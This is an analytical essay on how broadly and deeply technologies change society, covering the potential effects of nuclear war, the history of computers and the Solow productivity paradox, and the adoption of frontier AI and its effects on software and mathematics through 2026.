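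None of this makes nuclear weapons nearly as broad as electricity or the computer. On any reasonable list of domains, their realised effects are deep in war and diplomacy, considerable in government, and slight or local in most of the rest. Dividing war into narrower categories, such as nuclear strategy, conventional war between great powers and civil war, would make the weapons look even narrower, since they have had little influence on how most civil wars go.

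### What a large nuclear war would do

All of those effects come from weapons that nobody has used in war since Nagasaki. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States had retired the rest but not yet dismantled them. Of the stockpiled warheads, 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable warheads. China has about 620 and is adding more.

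The world has far fewer nuclear weapons than at the Cold War peak in the mid-1980s, which L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* puts at more than 70,000. But the number ready for use has begun to rise again. That number has also become harder to check because New START, the last treaty that required Russia and the United States to declare their deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

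A war fought with a large part of these arsenals would have effects beyond the domain of war. Blast and fire would kill people in the target cities, and the loss of ports, power grids and banks would disrupt places that were not bombed. Jervis wrote in 1988 that it was far from clear whether economies would ever recover. The widest effect might come through the weather. Burning cities produce soot, and hot air carries some of it upwards. Sunlight then warms the soot, which makes it rise into the stratosphere. There is no rain there to wash it out, so it can block sunlight for years. This would shorten growing seasons and cause harvests to fail in countries that took no part in the war.

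In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues followed this chain from soot to climate, from climate to crops and fisheries, and from there to the food that each country would have if international trade in it stopped. These are four of their six scenarios:

| Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
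|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three scenarios represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between Russia and the United States with their allies. In every case hunger threatens several times as many people as the bombs kill. The last scenario needs slightly more warheads than all countries together have deployed today. India and Pakistan seem unable to fight the 500-weapon war for now. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes Kristensen and Korda's estimates, put their combined total at about 350 warheads in early 2025, most of them probably with yields well below 100 kilotons. They do have the weapons to fight the two smaller wars.

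The soot estimate is the least certain part of the calculation. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire after a single explosion and applied the result to a war with 100 weapons. They found that only a small part of the soot would rise high enough to last, too little for a nuclear winter. Robock and others objected that the simulation used a spread-out American suburb, which has far less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city. A team at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the outcome depends heavily on how much fuel the burning area contains. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at nearly every step, from how cities burn to how societies would cope.

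The famine figures could therefore be several times too high, particularly for the smaller wars. But they also leave out some harm. A team at Pennsylvania State University calculated in 2025 that the largest war could cut world maize production by about 80%, and by a further 7 percentage points once damage to the ozone layer let in more ultraviolet light. Even without a nuclear winter, such a war would kill hundreds of millions of people, and trade with their countries would collapse. Jervis doubted that a nuclear war would cause a total nuclear winter, but still expected its worldwide effects to be ten times those of any earlier war.

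Nuclear weapons have thus had narrow effects so far, though their potential effects are extremely broad. This potential doesn't depend on future inventions, whereas forecasters can make almost any technology look broad by assuming enough of them. The warheads exist, crews train to launch them, and the missiles can fly from one continent to another in about half an hour.

This breadth is unusual, though. Electricity changed medicine because hospitals use it, whereas a nuclear war would change medicine by destroying hospitals and leaving the remaining ones without drugs or power. An assessment of what a technology can contribute to society can reasonably leave out such effects, but an assessment of how much of society it can alter has to include them, weighted by their probability, which nobody knows. If the chance of a war that killed 5 billion people were only one in a thousand each year,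 the expected toll would still be 5 million deaths a year, about one-twelfth of the current number of deaths worldwide.

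## Early information technology: was it broad and shallow?

Early information technology was broad, but it is less clear that it was shallow. It is usually called broad but shallow because almost half of American workers used a computer at work by the mid-1990s, yet economists had spent a decade looking for the effect on productivity and had found little. Its use was less even than one might assume from the number of users. Most of the evidence for shallowness comes from national output figures, which reflect depth multiplied by breadth, so a technology can look shallow in them just because firms have not yet spent much on it.

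### How far computers spread

The US Census Bureau asked households about computers in October 1984, 1989, 1993 and 1997. *Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger, 1999) describes the results of the 1997 survey. The table combines the Bureau's figures with workplace figures from *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) for the 1980s and *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (NCES) for the 1990s.

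| Year | Workers using a computer at work | Adults using a computer anywhere | Households with a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 25% | 18% | 8% |
| 1989 | 37% | 28% | 15% |
| 1993 | 46% | 36% | 23% |
| 1997 | 50% | About 50% | 37% |

Workplaces adopted computers well before homes did. Household ownership did not reach half until 2000, according to InternetNews' *Computer, Net Access Standard for Many Americans*, so early computing changed working life far more widely than family life. Use at work still took 13 years to grow from a quarter of workers to half, and generative AI has spread at least as fast so far, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Firms had started earlier. In a sample cited by The New York Review of Books, the share of businesses investing in computers rose from about 40% in 1977 to more than 80% by the late 1990s.

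Computers were also concentrated in certain industries. Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, cites an estimate by Robert McGuckin and Kevin Stiroh that eight of 34 American industries used 88.5% of the country's computers. Trade, "other services", and finance (with insurance and real estate) together used 76.6%, but these three industries also produced more than half of private output. "Other services" alone includes hospitals, hotels and law firms, so computer use would look more widespread if they were listed separately. The industries with few computers included farming, mining and construction.

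Counts of computers also miss the chips inside other machines. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998) gives the example of drivers with antilock brakes, who would not have told a census-taker that they were using a computer. Early information technology was therefore broad, especially at work, although most Americans still did not use a computer in the early 1990s.

### The Solow paradox

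In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a newspaper review of a book on American manufacturing, the economist Robert Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line became known as the Solow paradox.

It attracted attention because productivity had been growing slowly for years. American total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by only 0.2% a year afterwards, in the figures Triplett gives. Growth in output per hour fell from 2.9% to 1.1%. Many people hoped that computers would end the slowdown, and were disappointed when they did not. But computers may still have helped, if something else was holding productivity back by more than they were raising it. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, thought that the slowdown was a real problem but "not a computer problem".

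Oliner and Sichel asked how much growth computers could plausibly have added. They used growth accounting, a method that divides a country's growth among the things that went into producing it. The contribution of any one input is

contribution = share of income × growth rate of the input

An input's share of income is what it earns for its owners as a fraction of everything that businesses produce. This can't be observed directly for computers because most firms own theirs and pay no rent, so Oliner and Sichel estimated what the rent would be. A dollar's worth of computers lost about 24.3 cents of its value each year, mostly because better models came out, and the owner needed a further 12.3 cents or so to match the return on other investments. That made the annual rent 36.6 cents per dollar of computers, compared with 15.4 cents for other equipment and buildings.

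Even at that high rent, computers earned an average of only 0.6% of business income between 1970 and 1992, because the total value of firms' computers was so small. The stock of computers grew by 27.6% a year. Multiplying the two figures gives computers' contribution to growth, which was about 0.17 percentage points a year, or 0.16 with unrounded figures, out of total growth of 2.77%. Oliner and Sichel concluded that computers were not "everywhere" in the sense that matters for growth.

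They then tried several more generous assumptions:

- If investment in computers brought very large benefits to other firms, the contribution would be 0.32 points.
- If computers earned a gross return of 81% a year, as Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had estimated from data on 367 large firms, it would be 0.35 points for 1987–91.
- Alan Krueger had found that people who used computers at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar people who did not. The share of workers using them rose by 12.8 percentage points between 1984 and 1989. If the full 15% reflected higher productivity, computers added 1.92% over the five years, or 0.38 points a year.

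The last estimate is probably too high. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later found a similar wage premium for German workers who used pencils, which suggests that employers gave computers to people who were already better paid.

Counting software and the staff who ran the systems might have doubled the baseline figure, but it would still have been small. The baseline of 0.16 may also be too high, for two reasons. If nobody had invented computers, firms would have spent some of the money on other useful equipment. Much of what computers earned also went towards replacing them, so they added only 0.06 points a year to output net of depreciation.

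Oliner and Sichel's result explains why the productivity statistics looked as they did, but it is weak evidence that computers were shallow. Their baseline assumed that a dollar invested in computers earned the same return as a dollar invested in anything else, so their method could not have shown that computers were transforming the offices that bought them. Their total was low because computers accounted for a small share of income, which means that computers were still rather narrow when weighted by cost. This is nearly the reverse of the usual description of computers as broad and shallow, because an office with a computer on every desk may spend far more on the people sitting at the desks.

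### Electricity and the engine as a yardstick

Gordon makes a more direct case for shallowness by comparing computers and the internet with five groups of inventions from 1860 to 1900. These are electricity, the internal combustion engine, the chemical and petroleum industries, the telephone and related inventions such as radio and film, and running water with indoor plumbing. Together they transformed daily life. In 1882 only 2% of houses in New York had a water connection, and city streets were full of horses and sometimes pigs.

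Gordon describes a critic who spent a week watching television and was surprised at how similar family life in repeats of 1950s programmes looked to life in the 1990s. A visitor to the 1890s would not have found such a similarity. Gordon also argues that no recent development in communications has brought a gain in speed comparable to that of the telegraph, which between 1840 and 1850 cut the time needed to send a one-page message from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes.

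Gordon's explanation is that computers get better while the people using them have the same number of hours in the day. His computer in 2000 had 100 times the memory and 60 times the speed of the one he bought in 1983, but he could not type or think any faster. The great advance in word processing came at the beginning, when people no longer had to retype a whole page to change a sentence. Later improvements, such as seeing the finished layout on the screen, were worth much less. Gordon concluded that the greatest benefits of computers probably lay a decade or more in the past.

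Gordon's argument about household life before the mid-1990s is hard to rebut. But the test is severe, because it compares one group of inventions with five and allows the older inventions most of a century to take effect. It also relies heavily on conditions at home, which early computers had barely reached. Some of the limits Gordon described as permanent were limits of the computers of the time. For example, Gordon wrote that trucks would always need at least one driver, but in 2025 driverless trucks began to carry freight between Dallas and Houston.

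### Was steam any deeper?

Computing looks different when compared with the early decades of older technologies. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied growth accounting to steam, electricity and information and communications technology (ICT). Crafts revised the steam figures in the 2003 paper on steam's slow spread through Britain. The table uses estimates from the later paper, and those for steam include railways.

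| Technology | Period | Contribution to yearly growth in labour productivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| ICT, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The figure of 0.68 is about four times Oliner and Sichel's 0.16, mainly because it covers software and communications equipment as well as computer hardware, and includes the fast-rising productivity of the industries that made them. Solow wrote his famous remark in the middle of a period when, on these estimates, information technology accounted for half the growth in American output per hour (0.68 out of 1.36 points).

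The comparison slightly favours information technology over steam because American statisticians use "hedonic" prices for computers, and nobody has done this for steam engines. The statisticians estimate what each feature, such as speed or memory, is worth and count a better machine at the same price as a price cut. Crafts estimates that this method adds a little under 0.2 points to the figure for information technology. Without it, the contribution would be about 0.5, still above the highest figure for steam. The estimates also omit most of the gains from reorganising work around each technology, and nobody knows which technology's figure would rise more if they were included.

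The comparison with electricity is closer. Before 1919 electricity's contribution to growth was only about half that of information technology before 1995. It rose to about 1 percentage point a year in the 1920s, but roughly 0.7 of that came from factories reorganising around individual electric motors, leaving about 0.3 from everything else. Crafts concluded that the true paradox was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon.

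A technology can add a lot to growth by being broad, so Crafts's estimates alone do not show that computers were deep. But the figures allow a comparison between technologies of about the same breadth, weighted by cost. Steam engines and railways together earned about 3.3% of British national income between 1850 and 1870, and information technology earned about the same share of American business income between 1974 and 1990. Yet information technology added almost twice as much to yearly growth. If it was shallow in those years, then steam was also shallow at its peak. Most people who call computers shallow are comparing them with everything steam and electricity eventually led to, including factory towns and suburbs.

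### What changed inside jobs

National output is also a poor measure of social depth. The strongest evidence that computers changed people's work comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a 2003 paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane.

Autor and colleagues started from the fact that computers of the time worked by following explicit rules. A programmer could write down the steps for adding up a column of figures or sorting records, but not for persuading a customer or diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. They therefore expected computers to replace workers in routine tasks and make workers more valuable in non-routine tasks that used the results. To test this, they combined descriptions of what each occupation involved, from a US government handbook called the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, with employment data for 1960 to 1998.

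Work shifted from routine tasks towards analysis and dealing with people, most of all in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Those industries had shown little sign of this shift in the 1960s, before most of them had computers, which makes it less likely that they were changing anyway. Autor and colleagues estimated that the shift could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. Secretaries, for example, went from mostly typing to mostly organising, but a census would still have recorded them as secretaries.

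The direction of the shift is better established than its size. The 60% estimate depends on a model of how tasks translate into demand for education, and other changes, such as foreign trade and weaker unions, affected jobs in the same years.

In some smaller domains, computers changed nearly everything well before the mid-1990s. *The New York Times* set its last pages in hot metal in July 1978, and within a few years computers had ended the trade, which took years to learn. By the mid-1960s, American Airlines had replaced its paper-card system for seat reservations with a central computer. From 1971, CT scanners, which use a computer to combine many X-ray measurements into one picture, let doctors see a slice of a living brain without surgery. A list of domains as broad as "media", "transport" and "medicine" would not show how deep these changes were. Early information technology was thus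 deep in scattered small domains and moderately deep in office work, but it had little effect on many kinds of manual and personal work.

### Did statisticians miss the gains?

Another possibility is that computers made the economy much more productive but the statistics failed to record it. More than three-quarters of American computers were in trade, finance and other services, whose output is hard to measure. Until the late 1990s, for example, American statisticians estimated much of banks' output from how much labour the banks used, so a cash machine that let a bank serve more customers with fewer staff could hardly raise its measured productivity. Triplett adds that statistics often leave out some benefits altogether, such as convenience and software that is easier to use.

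This argument is right about particular industries but doesn't easily explain the whole paradox. Businesses buy many of these services themselves. If statisticians underestimate what a bank does for a car maker, the bank looks less productive and the car maker more productive, but total output comes out about the same. Services were also hard to measure before 1973, so measurement would have to have become much worse after that to account for the slowdown. As early as 1940, more than half of American workers had jobs outside farming, mining, construction and manufacturing.

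Triplett also describes a simpler reason why people may think the statistics miss something. People count the number of new products, but growth depends on the percentage increase. An economy with 1,000 products needs 50 new ones to grow its range by 5%, but an economy with 50,000 products needs 2,500. People in the larger economy could see ten times as many new products each year as their grandparents did in the smaller one, even if innovation had slowed.

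The economist Chad Syverson made the best-known reply to the mismeasurement argument in 2017, though he was writing about a later slowdown, which began around 2005. Some people attributed that slowdown to a failure to count the value of free online services such as search and social media. Syverson pointed out that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced a lot of information technology. By 2015 the missing output in the United States was about $3 trillion a year, far more than even the largest estimates of what free internet services were worth to their users. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, the industries that make and service digital technology would also have needed to grow several times as fast as the data showed.

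Syverson's evidence does not settle the question for the 1970s and 1980s, when there were few free online services and the main problem was measuring ordinary services. In 2021 Syverson, with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, argued that another kind of mismeasurement does matter. When a firm installs computers, it also spends money on training people and redesigning its work. Statisticians count most of this spending as a cost rather than an investment, so productivity looks too low while the firm is reorganising and too high later, when the spending pays off. They called this the "productivity J-curve" and estimated that counting the investments that accompany hardware and software would have made American total factor productivity 15.9% higher by the end of 2017. That is a sizeable correction, but spread over several decades it would not turn the slowdown after 1973 into a boom.

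### Better computers, the same share

The economy's spending on computing changed surprisingly little while the machines improved enormously. In a 2007 history of computing performance, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computers had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure, with most of the gain coming after the Second World War. By official figures that Gordon cites, the price of computer hardware, adjusted for quality, fell by 19.4% a year from 1961 to 1999. Computing power that cost $1,700 at the beginning cost about $1 at the end. Even this may understate the fall, because the official index missed much of what people saved by moving from mainframes to personal computers.

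Jones shows that information technology's share of American value added has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985. If people had valued each extra unit of computing as much as the last, computers would have taken over most of the economy. Software is about 2% of gross domestic product, so by the weak-link formula in Jones's slides, an unlimited free supply would make the country only about 2% richer. The economic benefit of the 100-million-fold increase in desktop computers' transistors since the 1970s was limited in the same way. A computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but Jones notes that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

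Gordon's price data show that spending on computing had levelled off by the late 1990s. Between 1972 and 1987, people bought almost four times as much computing each time its price halved, so spending nearly doubled. Between 1995 and 1999, they bought only slightly more than twice as much for each halving, and spending rose by about 8%. Gordon takes this to mean that people had already found the most valuable uses. On Jones's account, other tasks were holding output back. The two explanations are compatible, because the user's time, which Gordon identifies as scarce, is a weak link.

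The 2% figure covers only the gain from having more of the kinds of software that exist. As with other weak links, losing existing software would do far more harm than adding more would do good, since banks could not make payments and most airlines could not fly. The figure also excludes software that automates new tasks, and on Jones and Tonetti's reading of American history, most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for new tasks.

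Capability depth, measured by speed and cost, was perhaps greater for computing than for any other technology in history. Social depth depended on how much of the work was calculation. Computers completely changed payroll departments that had spent most of their time on arithmetic, but hardly changed schools, where teachers had never spent much time calculating.

### What "early" leaves out

A claim about information technology "from the 1950s to about the mid-1990s" ends just before American productivity growth rose. Output per hour grew by 1.54% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001. That increase of 0.89 percentage points is about the same as the rise in information technology's contribution in Crafts's table, from 0.87 to 1.79. *What's New About the New Economy?* (Bosworth and Triplett, 2001) reports that information-processing equipment and software rose from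 9% of business investment in 1990 to 22% in 1999.

Gordon doubted that the revival went very deep. He attributed 0.54 percentage points of the 2.82% yearly growth in output per hour between late 1995 and late 1999 to the economic boom, since firms get more out of their existing staff when demand rises quickly. Much of the remaining improvement was in making computers and other durable goods. In the other 88% of the economy, total factor productivity grew no faster than before, despite the new equipment.

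Events soon went against part of that argument. A recession began in 2001 and firms cut their spending on technology, but output per hour still rose by 2% that year, when any gains due to the boom should have reversed. Retailers and wholesalers made large gains, partly by using computers to manage their stock and deliveries. Growth in output per hour later slowed, from an average of 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 to 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown started before the financial crisis of 2008 and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. That fits both the view that computers had caused the revival and Gordon's suspicion that their gains would run out.

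"Shallow" describes the years before 1995 better than the decade after, though even that decade looks more like a one-time gain than a permanent rise in productivity growth. How long the revival in productivity growth took depends on the starting date. If computing began in 1951 with UNIVAC I, the first commercial mainframe sold in the United States, the delay was about 44 years, close to the 40 years that electricity took. If it began with the personal computers of the late 1970s, the delay was less than 20 years. Gordon prefers the earlier date and uses it to argue against the idea that computers needed more time, since banks, insurers and airlines had been getting good results from mainframes since the 1960s.

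### Broad first and deep later?

The history of electricity suggests that a general-purpose technology may become broad first and deep later, as people learn to reorganise their work around it. IMF (2025) describes the similar reorganisation around computers as reshaping firms' administration. The econometric study *ICT as a general purpose technology* finds a similar sequence, in which investment in information technology was associated with lower productivity at first and with faster technical progress only after a period of learning. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had large effects after a delay, which was shorter for information technology than for the other two.

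A technology's largest effects can also be delayed when depth comes before breadth, as happened with steam. Steam had remade mine drainage, and then cotton spinning, long before most of the economy used it, and its largest effect on growth came when it spread to railways and more kinds of factory. Computers followed both patterns. They had deeply changed airline reservations and typesetting before most people had seen a computer, and they were on millions of desks for years before firms changed much about how the people at those desks worked together.

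The pattern is also hard to test, because its truth depends on what counts as the same technology. Suburbs are easy to distinguish from the electric motors that helped create them, but smartphones, online shops and AI models are all plausibly computers. If they all count as the same technology as the machines of the 1950s, computing will almost certainly turn out to be deep eventually, since some later invention will make it so. The computer was already very broad by 1995, but if the internet and AI are treated as separate technologies, it had not yet changed most people's lives very much outside the office and a few specialised trades.

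## Frontier AI so far: breadth, depth, speed and reversibility

By May 2026, 45% of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs, about the same share as used a computer at work in 1993. Generative AI is software that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The main surveys do not separate frontier models from older and cheaper ones, so their figures cover more than frontier AI. The best evidence of what frontier models have changed comes from a few fields, especially software and mathematics.

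### How widely people use it

The 45% is an estimate by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, who survey about 5,000 American adults every quarter. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds figures from the same survey on how much of people's work involves AI. The two sources together give very different impressions of its reach:

| United States, spring 2026 | Share |
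|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their jobs in the past week | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which workers used it | 6.3% |
| Work hours that workers think it saved | 2.2% |

The first two rows count both a manager who asks a chatbot to polish one email and a programmer who uses a model all day. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90% of users work with the tools every week, but only a quarter do so every day.

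The figures for work have all risen since late 2024, when workers used AI in about 4.1% of their hours. Bick and colleagues find that the average user's weekly hours of AI use at work have stayed roughly flat, which suggests that most of the growth came from new users. A FRED Blog post suggests that existing users have also come to rely on AI more. However, the Stanford lab lists a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues in which use at work fell.

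Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped them do. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share is 87% among computer and information research scientists and 80% among chief executives, but only 8% among receptionists and 5% among animal caretakers. Of the people who read documents to gather technical information, 61% use AI to do it. Nobody in the sample used it to drive a truck or prepare a treatment area for a patient.

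Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow", because in 60% of occupations most workers do not use AI, and no task has a usage rate above 70%. "Shallow" here means that few of the people who do a job use the technology, not that it changes their work only a little. If 30% of the people who write research reports use AI, it may have transformed those users' work or saved each of them five minutes. The finding is better read as a limit on breadth, and it does not measure depth.

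A model's capabilities are also only a rough guide to who uses it. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the survey, gives the example of medical secretaries and administrative assistants. One prediction based on their tasks put their use at 61%, but the survey found 16.8%, perhaps because they handle confidential records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers, at 49%, use it about twice as much as common measures predict. Some occupations in the survey have as few as 20 respondents, though, so the figure for a single occupation could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

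Surveys of workers also miss tasks that no worker does any more. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a restaurant operator reported that AI order-taking had eliminated a drive-through job. That would leave fewer workers to report using AI.

### Firms and countries

Counting firms gives much lower figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts the share at 24% by October. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025, which found, respectively, that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

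These results are compatible because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, one employs 100 people and the other nine employ one person each. If only the large firm adopts AI and half its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 46% of workers use it, and 92% of workers work for a firm that has adopted it. In the real economy, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. According to the Census Bureau, 37% of these large firms used AI in spring 2026.

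Trends in the Census figures are harder to interpret than their levels. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, and by Allen's calculation the reported rate in manufacturing jumped by 159%. A chart spanning the change would show a sharp rise in AI use, mostly because of the new wording.

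Many firms that use AI make only limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI do so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions, such as sales, that the Census Bureau asks about. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations. All of them had been through the bank's training programme, so the 86% is too high for small businesses in general. The gap between the two figures is more informative, because these firms are probably better prepared than most to integrate AI.

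Use is also uneven across countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that, in matching surveys early in the year, 43.0% of workers in the United States used AI for their jobs, compared with 36.3% in the United Kingdom and 25.6% in Italy, the highest and lowest of the six European countries covered. The gap in hours is wider, with American workers spending 5.2% of their working time using AI, about double the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. More than 35% of firms used AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, but less than 10% did in Greece, Poland and several other European countries.

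Use also varies with education. In the European Union, 49.0% of highly educated people used generative AI in 2025, compared with 22.3% of people with little education, according to figures cited in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026). In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that use probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Generative AI is already about as widespread among American workers as computers were in 1993, but it is much less widespread worldwide.

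### Faster than the PC and the internet?

In a 2024 paper, Bick and colleagues measured each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. They used the IBM PC for the personal computer (August 1981), the opening of the internet to commercial traffic (April 1995) and ChatGPT for generative AI (November 2022). Two years after ChatGPT's release, almost 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and about 20% for the PC after three.

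Most of that lead came from outside work. At work, 27% of people used generative AI after two years and 25% used a PC after three, a similar pace. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for the PC. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Bick and colleagues raise the estimate of overall AI use in late 2024 to 45% and find that AI was ahead of the PC at work too.

AI's lead over PCs in workplace use has since grown, but its size depends on the start date chosen for each technology. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* counts AI from 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, and PCs from the first models in 1977.

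| Starting points | Years until about 45% of workers used generative AI | Years until about 45% used a computer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) and the IBM PC (1981) | 3.5 | 12 |
| GPT-2 (2019) and the first PCs (1977) | 7 | 16 |

AI spread more than three times as fast as the PC with the later starting points. With the earlier ones, it spread a little over twice as fast as the PC and about as fast as the internet. Neither choice is obviously right. Bick and colleagues picked their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs but had few practical uses, whereas some people were running small businesses on the PCs of the late 1970s.

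The bigger problem is that adopting a PC and adopting AI meant different things. A PC in 1984 cost well over a thousand dollars, so buyers had to expect a substantial benefit. Anyone can try ChatGPT for free in a minute. The low cost explains part of AI's fast spread, but it also makes each new user weaker evidence that the technology is valuable. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, also attributes the fast spread partly to the fact that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and needs no special training. Those computers, phones and networks took decades to build, and measures of AI's adoption speed don't count that time.

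Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years. This figure is more plausible as an average for the countries surveyed than as "global adoption", as the United Nations University calls it in its summary. Fifty-three percent of the world would be more than 4 billion people, while Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems.

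AI has therefore moved quickly from first use to wide adoption. Most industries have barely begun to move from adoption to full effect, and cheap access does little to speed that up. A factory owner in 1900 could buy an electric motor long before knowing how to lay out a factory around it, and a firm that gives every employee a chatbot may be in a similar position.

### Software

Frontier AI has changed programming more than any other large occupation. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, which also states that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The engineers increasingly tell the model what to build and then review the result, instead of writing code line by line.

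This is a change in how people work as well as in what models can do. In 2022, programmers spent most of a typical day writing and correcting code, and at Anthropic the model now does most of that work. But Anthropic is an extreme case, because it builds the model, and because its staff know better than anyone how to use it. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, only about 79% of software developers used generative AI for work.

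The 45-fold increase is also a poor measure of how much the company's output of useful software grew. When code takes almost no effort to write, people write more of it for smaller benefits, such as tests, experiments and single-use tools. Somebody still has to decide what the software should do and check that it does it, and those tasks are weak links. Studies that UNU summarises found a productivity gain of about 26% in software development, but they tested earlier tools. The gain for a programmer in late 2026 is probably much larger than that but much smaller than 45-fold.

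In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Companies used to avoid rewriting programs of this size because it could take a whole team a year or more. Rewrites suit AI unusually well, since the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do. Even so, when a job takes two weeks instead of a year, managers start to approve projects they would once have rejected.

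The effect on jobs is less certain. UNU reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, which would fit with AI doing work that firms used to give to beginners. Yet *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes that payrolls in computer services peaked in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. AI cannot have caused the first part of that decline, and the actual causes, perhaps higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic, may have kept reducing jobs afterwards.

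### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

The jump in capability was even greater in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Theoretical computer scientists had worked on the conjecture for more than 20 years. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

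The conjecture concerns the limits of approximation. One example is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody can solve quickly. Since the 1990s, computers have been able to quickly find a division guaranteed to have at least about 88% as many links between the groups as the best one. The new theorem implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, and similar limits now apply to many other problems.

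One day earlier, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had posted *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which overturned two assumptions that researchers had used for decades to argue that certain problems can't be solved much faster. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The first problem, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Solving it for a list of length n had seemed to take time proportional to n², but the new method takes time proportional to n^1.9992.

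For a list of a billion numbers, the saving is n^0.0008, or about 1.7%, even if the new method is otherwise as simple as the old one. Nobody will solve a practical problem faster because of it. The result matters because many other papers had relied on the assumption that no saving, however small, was possible.

Several older and more famous problems followed. AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that in early December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the possible shapes of space.

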